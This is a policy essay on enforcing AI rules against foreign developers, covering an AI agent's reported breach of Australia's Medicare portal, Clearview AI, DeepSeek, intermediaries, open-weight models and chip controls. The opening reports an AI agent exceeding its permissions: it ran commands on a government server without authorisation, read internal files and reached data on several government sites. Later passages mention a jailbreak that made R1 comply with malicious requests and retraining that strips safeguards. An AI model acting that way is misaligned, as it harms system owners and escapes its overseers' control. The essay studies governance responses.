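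The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

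#### Who knew, and when

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. On 10 September the team emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email, and Albanese told the public on 24 September.

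The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 29 to tell Australia. Only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days, but a law like New York's, which requires developers to report a critical incident within 72 hours of learning of it, could have removed most of the other 29 if its definition had covered a breach this small.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon also agreed the breach might never have been discovered without the email. The agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites.

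#### Which law applied

Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to access restricted data without authority. The Code's computer offences cover conduct entirely abroad if a result occurs in Australia, so it did not matter that OpenAI's staff, and probably its computers, were elsewhere. The attorney-general must consent before prosecutors can charge a foreign company over conduct wholly abroad.

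The offence itself would be hard to prove. OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to", but a prosecutor must also prove that someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), calls AI agents "a poor fit" for such offences, because an agent is not a legal person and cannot hold an intention. The prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff had that intention, though they apparently did not know what the agent was doing.

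This offence requires more than carelessness, but Australian courts can attribute intention to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wants a prosecution and says OpenAI could have prevented the hack by disconnecting the computer from the internet. That is good evidence of carelessness, but it isn't enough to prove the offence.

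American prosecutors would have similar trouble. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some legal experts expect criminal investigations to face an extremely high burden without evidence that developers designed their models to hack.

A conviction would not cost OpenAI much either. Under the usual formula for converting a prison term into a corporate fine, the maximum fine for unauthorised access would be about A$200,000. OpenAI says it spends more than US$500,000 a day looking for past incidents, so the fine would equal less than seven hours of that spending.

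Other Australian laws can reach foreign companies, but their rules fit this case even less well. The law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* explains that the Privacy Act can cover foreign companies with an "Australian link". But that Act protects personal information, and OpenAI says its agent took none. The *Cyber Security Act 2024* has a section on extraterritoriality, but its main duties concern smart devices and ransom payments.

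#### What Australia can do

In November, a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. The government plans to write a law that covers such conduct, as part of national AI standards due in 2027. A new regulator would be able to penalise developers that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents "rapidly".

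The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would no longer need to prove that anyone intended the break-in. Australia already has an offence of this type for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials. But evidence of what OpenAI did or failed to do would still be in California, and Sparke Helmore expects jurisdiction and delay to make such evidence hard to collect.

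For now, Australia depends on OpenAI's wish to stay on good terms with it. Kwon flew in from the United States to answer the inquiry's questions, and OpenAI said it would welcome compulsory reporting. A company with no plans in Australia might have ignored the inquiry's invitation.

The official review of the incident, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, seems to recognise this. To "maximise leverage" over frontier developers, it recommends encouraging them to set up research, training and safety work in Australia. Once a developer has a laboratory in Sydney, Australia can regulate what it does there without waiting for harm.

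### Limits on American laws

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors sued an Australian bank over shares they had bought in Australia, arguing that some of the deception had happened at the bank's Florida subsidiary. The Supreme Court dismissed the claim because the securities law was concerned with share sales in the United States, and these sales had happened elsewhere.

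Courts now look first for a clear statement that the law applies abroad. If they find none, they ask whether the conduct the law focuses on took place in the United States. The wording of a federal AI law could therefore decide whether it covered Lab C. If Congress regulated the release of models to American users, the law would cover C as soon as C served Americans. If Congress regulated training and said nothing about foreign developers, C could train in its own country and sell to Americans without breaking the law.

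#### States and interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred that no state may burden that trade too heavily. An AI developer could argue that California is in effect regulating laboratories in Texas.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakened that argument. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. They asked the Supreme Court to treat a state law as almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule, and five voted to uphold the dismissal of the farmers' case.

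But the Californian law applied only to pork sold in California. A state would have a much weaker case for punishing a developer over a model it had neither built nor offered there. New York's wording avoids this problem better than California's. The Supreme Court has also been stricter about state laws that burden trade with other countries. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), it struck down a local tax on Japanese shipping containers, partly because the tax could stop the national government from speaking "with one voice" on foreign trade. A Chinese developer might cite that case against SB 53.

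#### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could override the states' laws with a federal law, but it has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that the House had passed.

President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and the interstate commerce argument is harder to win after *Ross*. As of early December 2026, SB 53 is still in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect on 1 January. Anthropic's draft bill, as worded in October, would override some of these laws.

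Supporters of a single federal law usually have American companies in mind. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing the duties they impose, foreign developers that sell to Americans would also escape those duties.

### Models that never leave the company

Suppose Lab C trains a model as capable as any on sale and uses it only for its own research. The EU's AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market. According to one of its recitals, the duties on models also do not apply to a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

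The table shows how four laws would treat C in three situations. In all three, C's model is above every computing threshold, and C has $10 billion of revenue and no staff or computers in the place concerned.

| Law | C sells access there | C gives the model away online | C uses the model only in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered, with no open-source exception | Not covered |
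| New York RAISE Act | Covered | Probably covered, if New Yorkers can download it | Not covered |
| California SB 53 | Covered | Probably covered | Covered on its wording, but probably not in court |
| South Korea's AI Framework Act | Covered | Probably covered, if Koreans use it | Covered only if it affects the Korean market or users |

An in-house model can still do harm abroad. For example, the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was not a public product. Such a model could also be stolen, or help its owner build something more dangerous. Only the effects ground gives other countries much power over it, and they can generally use that power only after the harm has happened.

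Legislators can narrow the gap by making sales in their market depend on how a developer handles all its models. California and New York partly do this by requiring large developers to assess the risks of using their frontier models internally as well as the risks of releasing them. The EU could similarly require a developer that sells one model in Europe to report on a stronger model it doesn't offer there. This would cover most of today's leading developers, which want customers in rich countries, but not a military laboratory or a company that was funded by investors and sold nothing.

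### Whether EU rules spread worldwide

A country that can't make rules for foreign developers may still benefit if they follow the EU's rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, and argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that it requires a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who cannot easily move away, and a product that is cheaper to make in one version than in several. For AI, the dispute is mainly about whether making one version is cheaper.

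Christoph doubts that AI meets this condition, in an argument that Schwab and colleagues summarise. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and then had little reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. Under the AI Act, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full documentation and everyone else whatever their own law requires. A second set of documents adds little to the cost of the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because the rules may eventually require changes to the model itself.

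Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice already apply to the model, not to the product built around it. Making a different model for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the code end up following it worldwide.

Both arguments hold for some safety measures. A developer has to protect its trained parameters everywhere, because a copy stolen in Singapore is as useful to the thief as one stolen in Paris. It also needs to test a model only once. But it can filter users' questions and monitor their accounts with software that is separate from the model, and it could switch that software off outside Europe. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests falls between these cases, because a developer can make two versions from one expensive training run but must then test and maintain both.

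Suppose a developer spends $200 million on a safety programme, with $120 million going to testing and security and $80 million to filters and monitoring, and Europeans account for a fifth of its model's use. If the developer did only what Europe required, it could save about $64 million by switching off the filters and monitoring everywhere else. It would still spend $136 million, and most of that would also benefit people outside Europe.

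A developer could more easily vary the timing, by launching elsewhere first and finishing its tests before the European release. This would suit a developer like Lab B, which gained more from launching early than from saving on safety work. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans and Britons in March 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, while it dealt with regulators' questions about privacy. If a developer did the same with a dangerous model, the tests would come too late to protect people elsewhere, and perhaps Europeans too, since an epidemic or a cyberattack could spread to Europe.

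Whether a company applies one jurisdiction's rules worldwide depends heavily on the cost of making two versions, as Apple's products show. After the EU required a common charging socket, Apple put the new socket on iPhones worldwide. When another EU law made it allow rival app stores, it changed the software only for European users. The GDPR also spread less completely than Christoph's contrast suggests. In 2018 Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which put them outside the new law.

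The code also influences only the companies that sign it. When it opened for signature in 2025, Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that have not signed may choose to comply with the Act through measures that are easier to confine to Europe.

EU rules can also spread when other governments copy them, though governments have copied the vocabulary more than the law. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have provisions in at least three of the four areas they examined, but three quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to concern uses of an AI system as its capabilities, so officials usually have to wait for misuse before they can act.

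Anton Leicht, another writer they discuss, thinks that the EU's influence over foreign technology companies depended on few people paying attention, and that this is no longer the case. The US government now treats control of its own AI industry as a strategic matter. Leicht concludes that governments without a frontier developer should focus on how people and companies use AI in their own countries. They can do that, but a rule on how Australian hospitals use AI would not have stopped an agent in an American laboratory from breaking into the Medicare portal. Kenya and Nigeria are instead drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers that the study covers.

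## Enforcing against a developer with no local office or assets

Suppose the EU's AI Act covers Lab C because C sells its model to Europeans, and the AI Office finds that C skipped the required safety tests. C has no staff, property or bank account in Europe. The Commission can fine C, but someone must then deliver the decision, defend the evidence behind it, and find either money to seize or a local company that can cut C off from its customers.

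### Notice and evidence

A foreign court may refuse to help a regulator that did not properly notify the company of its decision. An authorised representative would solve this problem, but a company that intends to ignore the law is unlikely to appoint one. The Dutch data protection authority fined the website Locatefamily.com €525,000 for having no representative in the EU, and then had to find a way to collect the money from abroad.

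An international convention sets out how to deliver legal papers in another country, but it covers only civil and commercial matters, which may not include a regulator's fine. China is a party but does not accept delivery by post. Some companies are also hard to find. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, explains in *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) that some online services deliberately incorporate in places where the company register gives little information.

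Evidence is harder to get when the developer is abroad. *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (Kastlová, 2024), written for the board that coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, explains that officials may not investigate on another state's territory without that state's consent, even if the company agrees. The US Federal Trade Commission has agreements to help the Dutch and Irish privacy regulators, but they are not binding, and the Dutch one covers only conduct that both countries prohibit. The EU and the United States have a binding treaty on legal assistance, but it covers only criminal matters.

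If C is Chinese, answering the AI Office might be illegal, because China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving foreign law enforcement bodies data stored in China without official approval.

Within its own jurisdiction, the regulator can still buy access to C's model and test it, question C's customers, and fine C for refusing to answer. But it will probably not learn what happened inside C's laboratory.

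### Collecting the money

A fine is fairly easy to enforce against a company with local assets. Ofcom would ask a British court to confirm that the company owes the fine as a debt, and bailiffs could then seize and sell its property. If the company has no local assets, Ofcom has to look for property and people in other countries, and then hope that a court there will recognise the British judgment.

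In March 2026, Ofcom fined the American website 4chan £520,000 for failings that included having no age checks. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *US forum 4chan mocks UK watchdog as a giant hamster* that 4chan refused to comply and replied with a cartoon of a hamster. Ofcom had by then issued nearly £3 million in online safety fines, much of it unpaid, according to City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’*. 4chan has also sued Ofcom in Washington, and the law firm Katten described the case as awaiting a ruling on Ofcom's request to dismiss it.

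#### Why foreign courts refuse to collect fines

Courts in most countries will not enforce another state's criminal penalties or taxes, and some refuse to enforce foreign public law of any kind. *Dicey, Morris & Collins*, the leading English textbook on the subject, states the wider rule. A fine under the AI Act would almost certainly fall within that wider rule.

American courts decide whether a foreign judgment is a penalty by looking at its purpose, regardless of whether the foreign law is labelled civil or criminal. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court distinguished judgments that punish "an offence against the public justice of the State" from those that give an injured person a remedy. Twenty-nine states, including California, New York and Delaware, have adopted a 2005 model law that makes most foreign money judgments enforceable but excludes fines, penalties and taxes.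 Nine more use a 1962 version with the same exclusion. Judges could in theory still enforce a foreign fine out of respect for the other country, but Kastlová found no case in which one had.

The usual justification for refusing to collect foreign fines is that a court should not promote another government's policies. If American judges collected European fines for unsafe AI, they would have to explain why they would not collect a Chinese fine for publishing political criticism. They would have to judge foreign governments one at a time, which they prefer to leave to diplomats.

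Legislators can make exceptions. In 2000 Congress allowed foreign governments to ask the US attorney general for help enforcing certain penal judgments, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments* notes. Kastlová knew of no statute or treaty that would cover a European privacy fine. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments excludes administrative matters, and the United States has not ratified it.

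Compensation is much easier to enforce abroad than punishment. American courts have a strong presumption in favour of enforcing foreign judgments that compensate someone, even when a government won them, provided the foreign court had jurisdiction and the procedure was fair. If Services Australia sued OpenAI for the cost of repairing its Medicare portal and won, a Californian court would be far more likely to enforce that judgment than an Australian fine. An Arizona court once enforced a Canadian securities regulator's claim for the cost of its investigation.

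Legislators worried about foreign developers should therefore let victims sue for damages as well as letting the regulator impose fines. The right to sue doesn't help against a developer that skipped its tests but happened to cause no harm, because nobody has a loss to claim for.

### Clearview AI

The American company Clearview AI copies photos of faces from websites and social media and sells searches of them, mainly to police forces. It says it has collected more than 60 billion photos. The GDPR covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, and several regulators decided that Clearview was doing so without a legal basis. PPC Land lists the fines they imposed, and EDPB's *Facial recognition* adds a later French penalty for ignoring the first decision.

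| Country | Date | Fine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | PPC Land |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | PPC Land |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | PPC Land |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | PPC Land |
| France | April 2023 | €5.2 million | EDPB |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, and over €5 million more if the breaches continued | PPC Land |

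Clearview seems to have paid none of this. The French regulator confirmed to TechCrunch in 2023 that it had received nothing, in a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Dutch magazine Computable (2024) reported that Greece had also failed to collect. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb put the EU fines at roughly €100 million and said the company was ignoring them.

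Clearview AI maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it. It told reporters in 2024 that it had no place of business and no customers in the EU, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024). It never challenged the EU decisions in court. That may have been good legal tactics, because a company that appears before a foreign tribunal without disputing its jurisdiction can lose the right to dispute it later in an American court, and a company with no assets in Europe to seize gains little by appearing.

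#### The British litigation

Clearview did contest its penalty in Britain, and in October 2023 a tribunal cancelled the fine and the order to delete British residents' data. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, the tribunal accepted that the company's activities fell within the law's geographical reach but held that they were outside its subject matter, because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and government agencies.

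The Upper Tribunal disagreed in October 2025. It held that Clearview's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, and that serving foreign governments did not exempt the company. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the decision binds later cases. The ruling settled only whether the Information Commissioner had the power to act. The lower tribunal has yet to decide whether Clearview broke the law.

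Clearview then appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the issues:

- whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour;
- whether, if it does not, its work is closely enough related to monitoring by its customers;
- whether that work escapes the law because the customers are foreign states.

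The court had not published a judgment by early December. The most recent ruling is therefore the Upper Tribunal's, and it favours the regulator.

If the Commissioner wins again, the case goes back to the lower tribunal, more than four years after the fine. If he wins there too, he will have a British penalty of £7.5 million against a company in the United States, where courts do not collect such penalties. Clearview is more worried about the deletion order, because it argues that having to delete the data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

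#### Going after the executives

When it announced its fine, the Dutch authority said it would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's managers personally liable. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, argued that directors are already liable if they know about a violation, have the authority to stop it and choose not to.

In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austrian law makes some privacy violations a crime, so prosecutors could use cross-border procedures unavailable for an ordinary fine. Managers could face prison, which noyb says applies "in particular if traveling to Europe". Neither attempt has led to a published penalty against anyone. Hoan Ton-That, who ran the company when regulators issued most of the fines, has since left that job.

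#### What did change Clearview's behaviour

American litigation achieved more against Clearview than European regulators did. In 2022 the company settled a case under an Illinois law on biometric data by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies across the United States. It later agreed to settle a separate group of lawsuits in a deal that lawyers valued at more than $50 million. An appeals court has since thrown out that second settlement, partly because its benefits were "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. Clearview may now have to pay more, and it takes these cases seriously because the courts can reach its money.

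European regulators also had some success with Clearview's customers. Sweden fined its police about €250,000 in 2021 for using the service, and the Dutch authority warned local organisations to expect heavy fines if they used it. Clearview now says it has no EU customers. Europe has apparently closed its market to the company but has not been able to stop it from copying Europeans' photographs.

Most frontier developers differ from Clearview because they want European customers. Losing a fifth of its revenue would hurt Lab C, whereas Clearview says it earns nothing in Europe. But some dangers don't depend on sales. If C's agents broke into a Belgian hospital's computers during an internal test, Belgium's regulators would face much the same problem as they do with a company that scrapes photographs from abroad.

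### DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek had users it could lose. Its chatbot app topped the download charts in many countries in January 2025, and privacy regulators reacted within days.

The Italian data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called this answer completely inadequate and on 30 January used its GDPR powers to order DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data at once. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before, which reduced new downloads. But people who had already installed it could still use it, and the website still worked when journalists tried it after the order.

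DeepSeek cooperated more with Italy's competition authority, which opened a case in June 2025 over the lack of clear warnings that the chatbot could make things up. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding promises to improve its warnings. DeepSeek had previously denied being subject to Italian law, yet it negotiated with an Italian regulator, although the change required little of it.

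**Germany.** Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, found that DeepSeek was sending users' data to China without the safeguards the GDPR requires. In May 2025 she asked the company to fix this or withdraw its app, and it did neither. In June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The stores must consider such a report promptly, but they may decide to keep the app. The app apparently stayed in the German stores in the following months.

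DeepSeek appointed a local agent in South Korea in February 2025 and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to the country's privacy law. It suspended new downloads on 15 February on the privacy commission's recommendation, while existing users kept their access. The commission then found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, including the text of their prompts, which went to a company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts and rewrote its privacy policy, and new downloads resumed on 28 April.

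Taiwan, Australia, several American states and some South Korean ministries banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, and the Czech Republic followed in July. China's foreign ministry said that Beijing never requires companies to collect data illegally. The governments mostly relied on their authority over their own equipment and staff, so they did not need jurisdiction over DeepSeek or its cooperation. The bans reduced access only for officials at work.

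South Korea achieved the most, probably because its suspension caused the developer a real loss but was easy to get lifted. Its demands, such as rewriting a privacy policy, also cost almost nothing to meet compared with a $200 million safety programme, so the case is only weak evidence that a ten-week suspension would make Lab C run such a programme.

The Commission has announced no action against a Chinese developer under the AI Act since its enforcement powers began in August 2026. It does not publish every request for information, so a Chinese company may have received one. The Act requires little of DeepSeek's early models. Outside estimates put the training of R1 well below 10^25 operations, and DeepSeek published its parameters under a free licence. DeepSeek has until August 2027 to meet the few duties that remain. The first real test of enforcement will probably involve a larger and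 newer Chinese model.

### Pressure on intermediaries

When a regulator cannot reach a developer, it can often reach the companies that connect the developer with its customers. Apple, Visa and Microsoft have too much business in Europe to ignore an order there. The law firm Burges Salmon lists three options in the 4chan dispute: blocking by internet providers, removal from search results and limits on payments.

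Under British law, Ofcom can ask a court for these measures only if the company is still breaking its safety duties, and an unpaid fine is not enough. This limit is sensible, because blocking a service that has become safe would punish its users to collect a fine.

Payment firms are probably the most underrated of these intermediaries. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam emails and found that three banks processed the payments for over 95% of the drugs, software and fake luxury goods in their study. A spammer can replace a website in minutes but needs much longer to find a new bank. Payment firms can also act with little regard for fairness. In 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which said it lost 95% of its revenue, although no court had ordered them to stop.

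Blocking websites works less well when good alternatives exist. Brett Danaher and colleagues studied British blocks on pirated films in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020). Blocking only The Pirate Bay did not increase the use of legal services, because people found other pirate sites or ways round the block. Use of legal services did rise after later blocks on many sites at once. An AI regulator therefore has reason to act against all the main routes to a model together.

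Blocking a service can make a company comply if it wants to come back, as happened in Brazil. In August 2024 the social network X closed its Brazilian office and refused to name a legal representative. A Supreme Court judge blocked X nationwide and also took money from the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a separate company controlled by X's owner, Elon Musk. Within six weeks X had appointed a representative, suspended the accounts the court had listed, and paid about $5 million in fines. Meanwhile, millions of Brazilians lost a service they were using lawfully, and the court threatened anyone who got round the block with fines of about $9,000 a day. Taking one company's money for another's debt is also hard to defend, even if they have the same owner.

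| Route | Speed | How easily people can get round it | Harm to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| App stores | Days, if the store agrees or a court orders it | Easily, through the website or an app already installed | Low |
| Cloud companies that offer the model | Days to weeks | With some effort, by moving to a foreign host | High for businesses that have built products on it |
| Payment firms | Weeks | With difficulty for paid services, but irrelevant to free ones | Moderate, as paying customers lose access |
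| Network blocking | Days after a court order | Easily, with a virtual private network | High, and it can block unrelated sites by mistake |
| Public procurement | Immediate | Only by officials using their own devices | Very low |

A regulator should start at the bottom of that table, because a government can stop buying a model as soon as it becomes worried. The regulator could turn to the cloud companies next, giving hospitals and software firms enough notice to switch. Large businesses are also the customers least likely to evade an order, because they have lawyers and their own assets at risk.

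A developer's home government may object to foreign enforcement. Burges Salmon notes that the US Federal Trade Commission has warned American companies against complying with foreign censorship demands, citing Britain's Online Safety Act. A European rule about what a chatbot may say would invite the same response, but the US government would have less reason to object to a rule about protecting model weights from theft.

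### Open-weight models

None of these measures can recall a model whose parameters are already public. In February 2023, Meta released its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted a link to a copy on 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them directly between computers.

Even the original developer cannot reverse a release. When Runway deleted its Hugging Face page in 2024, including the popular image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, other users' copies stayed online. Others can also modify an open model after release. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on which the original repeated Chinese government positions. Similar methods could be used to remove a model's safeguards against helping with weapons.

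Few governments are equipped to enforce rules against a developer with no local office or assets. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements in an area that includes the governance of open-source AI.

#### Duties on hosts

A law could require websites such as Hugging Face to remove a model when a regulator orders it, or to refuse the most capable models until someone has published safety tests. The second duty is more useful because it applies before copies spread. A developer could avoid both by using a host in another country or a file-sharing network, which the person who leaked LLaMA used.

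These duties work better for very large models. The full version of R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs a server that typically costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most people who use it rent access from a hosting company, which a regulator can find and inspect. DeepSeek also released much smaller versions that run on a home computer, and duties on hosts can't stop someone from running a copy they have already downloaded. As chips and small models improve, home computers will probably be able to run models with more dangerous abilities.

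Fining hosts can also harm lawful users. Researchers use open models to study how AI fails, and small companies use them because they are cheap. A host facing large fines might remove any model it had doubts about, including many harmless ones. Limiting the host's duty to a short list of models above a capability threshold would do less harm than requiring it to screen every upload.

#### Duties on companies that deploy the model

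Local companies that build products on a foreign model are much easier to punish than the model's developer. Schwab and colleagues found that binding duties in the twenty jurisdictions they studied mostly fall on deployers, purchasers, platforms and firms that already have a regulator. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, as Help Net Security reports. If a Belgian company builds such a system on Lab C's open model, Belgium can punish the company even if nobody can reach Lab C.

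Deployers can add filters, monitor use and choose a different model, but they usually cannot discover or remove a dangerous ability that C created in training. Laufer and colleagues' model also gives a reason to worry about putting all the safety work on deployers. A terrorist group running C's model on its own machines will not follow a deployer's duties.

The best version of this duty would let companies use an open model only if its developer has met the safety standard or an independent body has tested the model. Officials can test it without C's help, because anyone can download it. An American government institute did this with DeepSeek's models in 2025. It reported that when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, R1's most secure version complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The institute had an interest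 in making American models look good, but other researchers can download the same DeepSeek model and check the result.

If the result were bad, C would then lose business customers in every country with such a rule. That would not undo the release, but C might consider the next one more carefully.

### Lab C's pressure points

Lab C earns $10 billion a year and gains $500 million by being careless. Suppose a fifth of its revenue, $2 billion, comes from Europe: $1 billion through cloud companies, $400 million through app stores, and $600 million from people who pay by card on its website. As in the earlier examples, C loses 40 cents of profit on each dollar of lost sales. The share of customers that each measure drives away is a plausible guess.

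| Pressure point | What happens | Cost to C |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine of $300 million | C ignores it | Nothing |
| Seizing what European firms owe C | App stores and cloud companies hold about a month's payments | $117 million, once |
| Public procurement | Public bodies cancel $100 million of cloud contracts | $40 million a year |
| App stores | Half the app's customers move to the website | $80 million a year |
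| Network blocking | Half the website's customers get round the block | $120 million a year |
| Payment firms | Two thirds of the website's customers leave | $160 million a year |
| Cloud companies | Nine tenths of these sales disappear | $360 million a year |

No single measure would cost C more than the $500 million a year it saves by not running the safety programme. If cloud companies and payment firms acted together, C would lose $520 million a year, so running the programme would be slightly cheaper. If the app stores joined them, customers who left the app would find it hard to pay on the website, and C's losses would reach about $650 million a year. These measures last until C complies, so the low chance of detection that weakens a fine no longer matters much once the regulator has caught C.

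Some of the pressure on C is hard to measure in money. Its executives may want to attend conferences in Paris or send their children to university there, and a criminal case would make that risky. Investors may also avoid a company that owes money to several governments, particularly if it hopes to sell shares abroad.

All these figures depend on Europe's share of C's sales. As with expulsion from an industry body, even a perfectly enforced ban outweighs C's gain only if it costs C more than $1.25 billion of sales a year. A country that buys $200 million of C's services therefore cannot change C's behaviour alone. C may also comply only in the version it releases in Europe.

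In some cases, no measure aimed at C's customers will work. C may sell nothing abroad because it is funded by investors or works for its own military. It may have already released the dangerous model and not care whether foreigners use the next one. Its government may cover its losses or forbid it to cooperate. Or Europe's own companies may depend so heavily on C's model that the regulator is afraid to cut them off. In these cases, a government has to look at what C buys from abroad, above all its chips.

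## Chips, trade rules and agreements between states

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia in California designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the only machines that can print their finest circuits. Governments with influence over these companies can hurt Lab C even if it sells nothing abroad. They can also use chips and trade to pressure C's government, which has the power over C that they lack.

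### Making chips depend on oversight

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes restricting access to chips both within countries and between them. A developer could accumulate large numbers of the latest chips only if it accepted domestic oversight, such as telling the government about big training runs in advance and sharing its safety tests. The states that make these chips would sign a "Secure Chips Agreement" and sell them only to states whose supervision of frontier developers met international standards. The agreement would follow the model of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the nuclear material that can be exported to countries that do not accept international safeguards.

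The scheme would leave almost all chip trade unaffected, because only about one chip in 400,000 is advanced enough to matter. The scheme needs few members, since the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. C could not rely on a stockpile for long, because each generation of chips soon falls behind the next.

Suppose C spends $3 billion a year on computing. If it had to rely on smuggled or inferior chips that raised this cost by more than a sixth, it would lose more than the $500 million it gains by being careless. It would then have a reason to run the safety programme, if that restored its access to good chips.

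Belfield describes several ways to check where chips are and what they are being used for. The last column of the table gives a likely way to evade each check.

| Check | How it works | How a developer might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Each chip has its own number, and sellers report every transfer | Lying about who the final buyer is |
| Chain of custody | The last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip, and auditors make random visits | Using a shell company that closes before the audit |
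| Usage checks | Auditors send random chips a puzzle, and a chip busy with an undeclared training run answers late | Splitting the run among data centres that nobody audits |
| Location checks | A trusted computer sends the chip a coded message and times the reply | Extracting the chip's secret key |
| Networking limits | Chips exchange data too slowly to train one large model together | Training methods that need less communication |
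| Remote switch-off | The chip slows down or stops unless it keeps receiving signed permission | Disabling the part that checks the permission |

The registry could begin with reports from six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and the largest cloud providers. Location checks work because a signal travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond. A chip that replies within a millisecond must therefore be within about 100 km of the computer that sent the message. A slow reply proves less, because network traffic can also cause a delay.

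The remote switch would be the strongest check, but buyers may refuse chips that a foreign government can turn off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. The suspicion alone gives Chinese companies a reason to prefer Chinese chips, even slower ones.

#### Smuggling, domestic chips and efficient training

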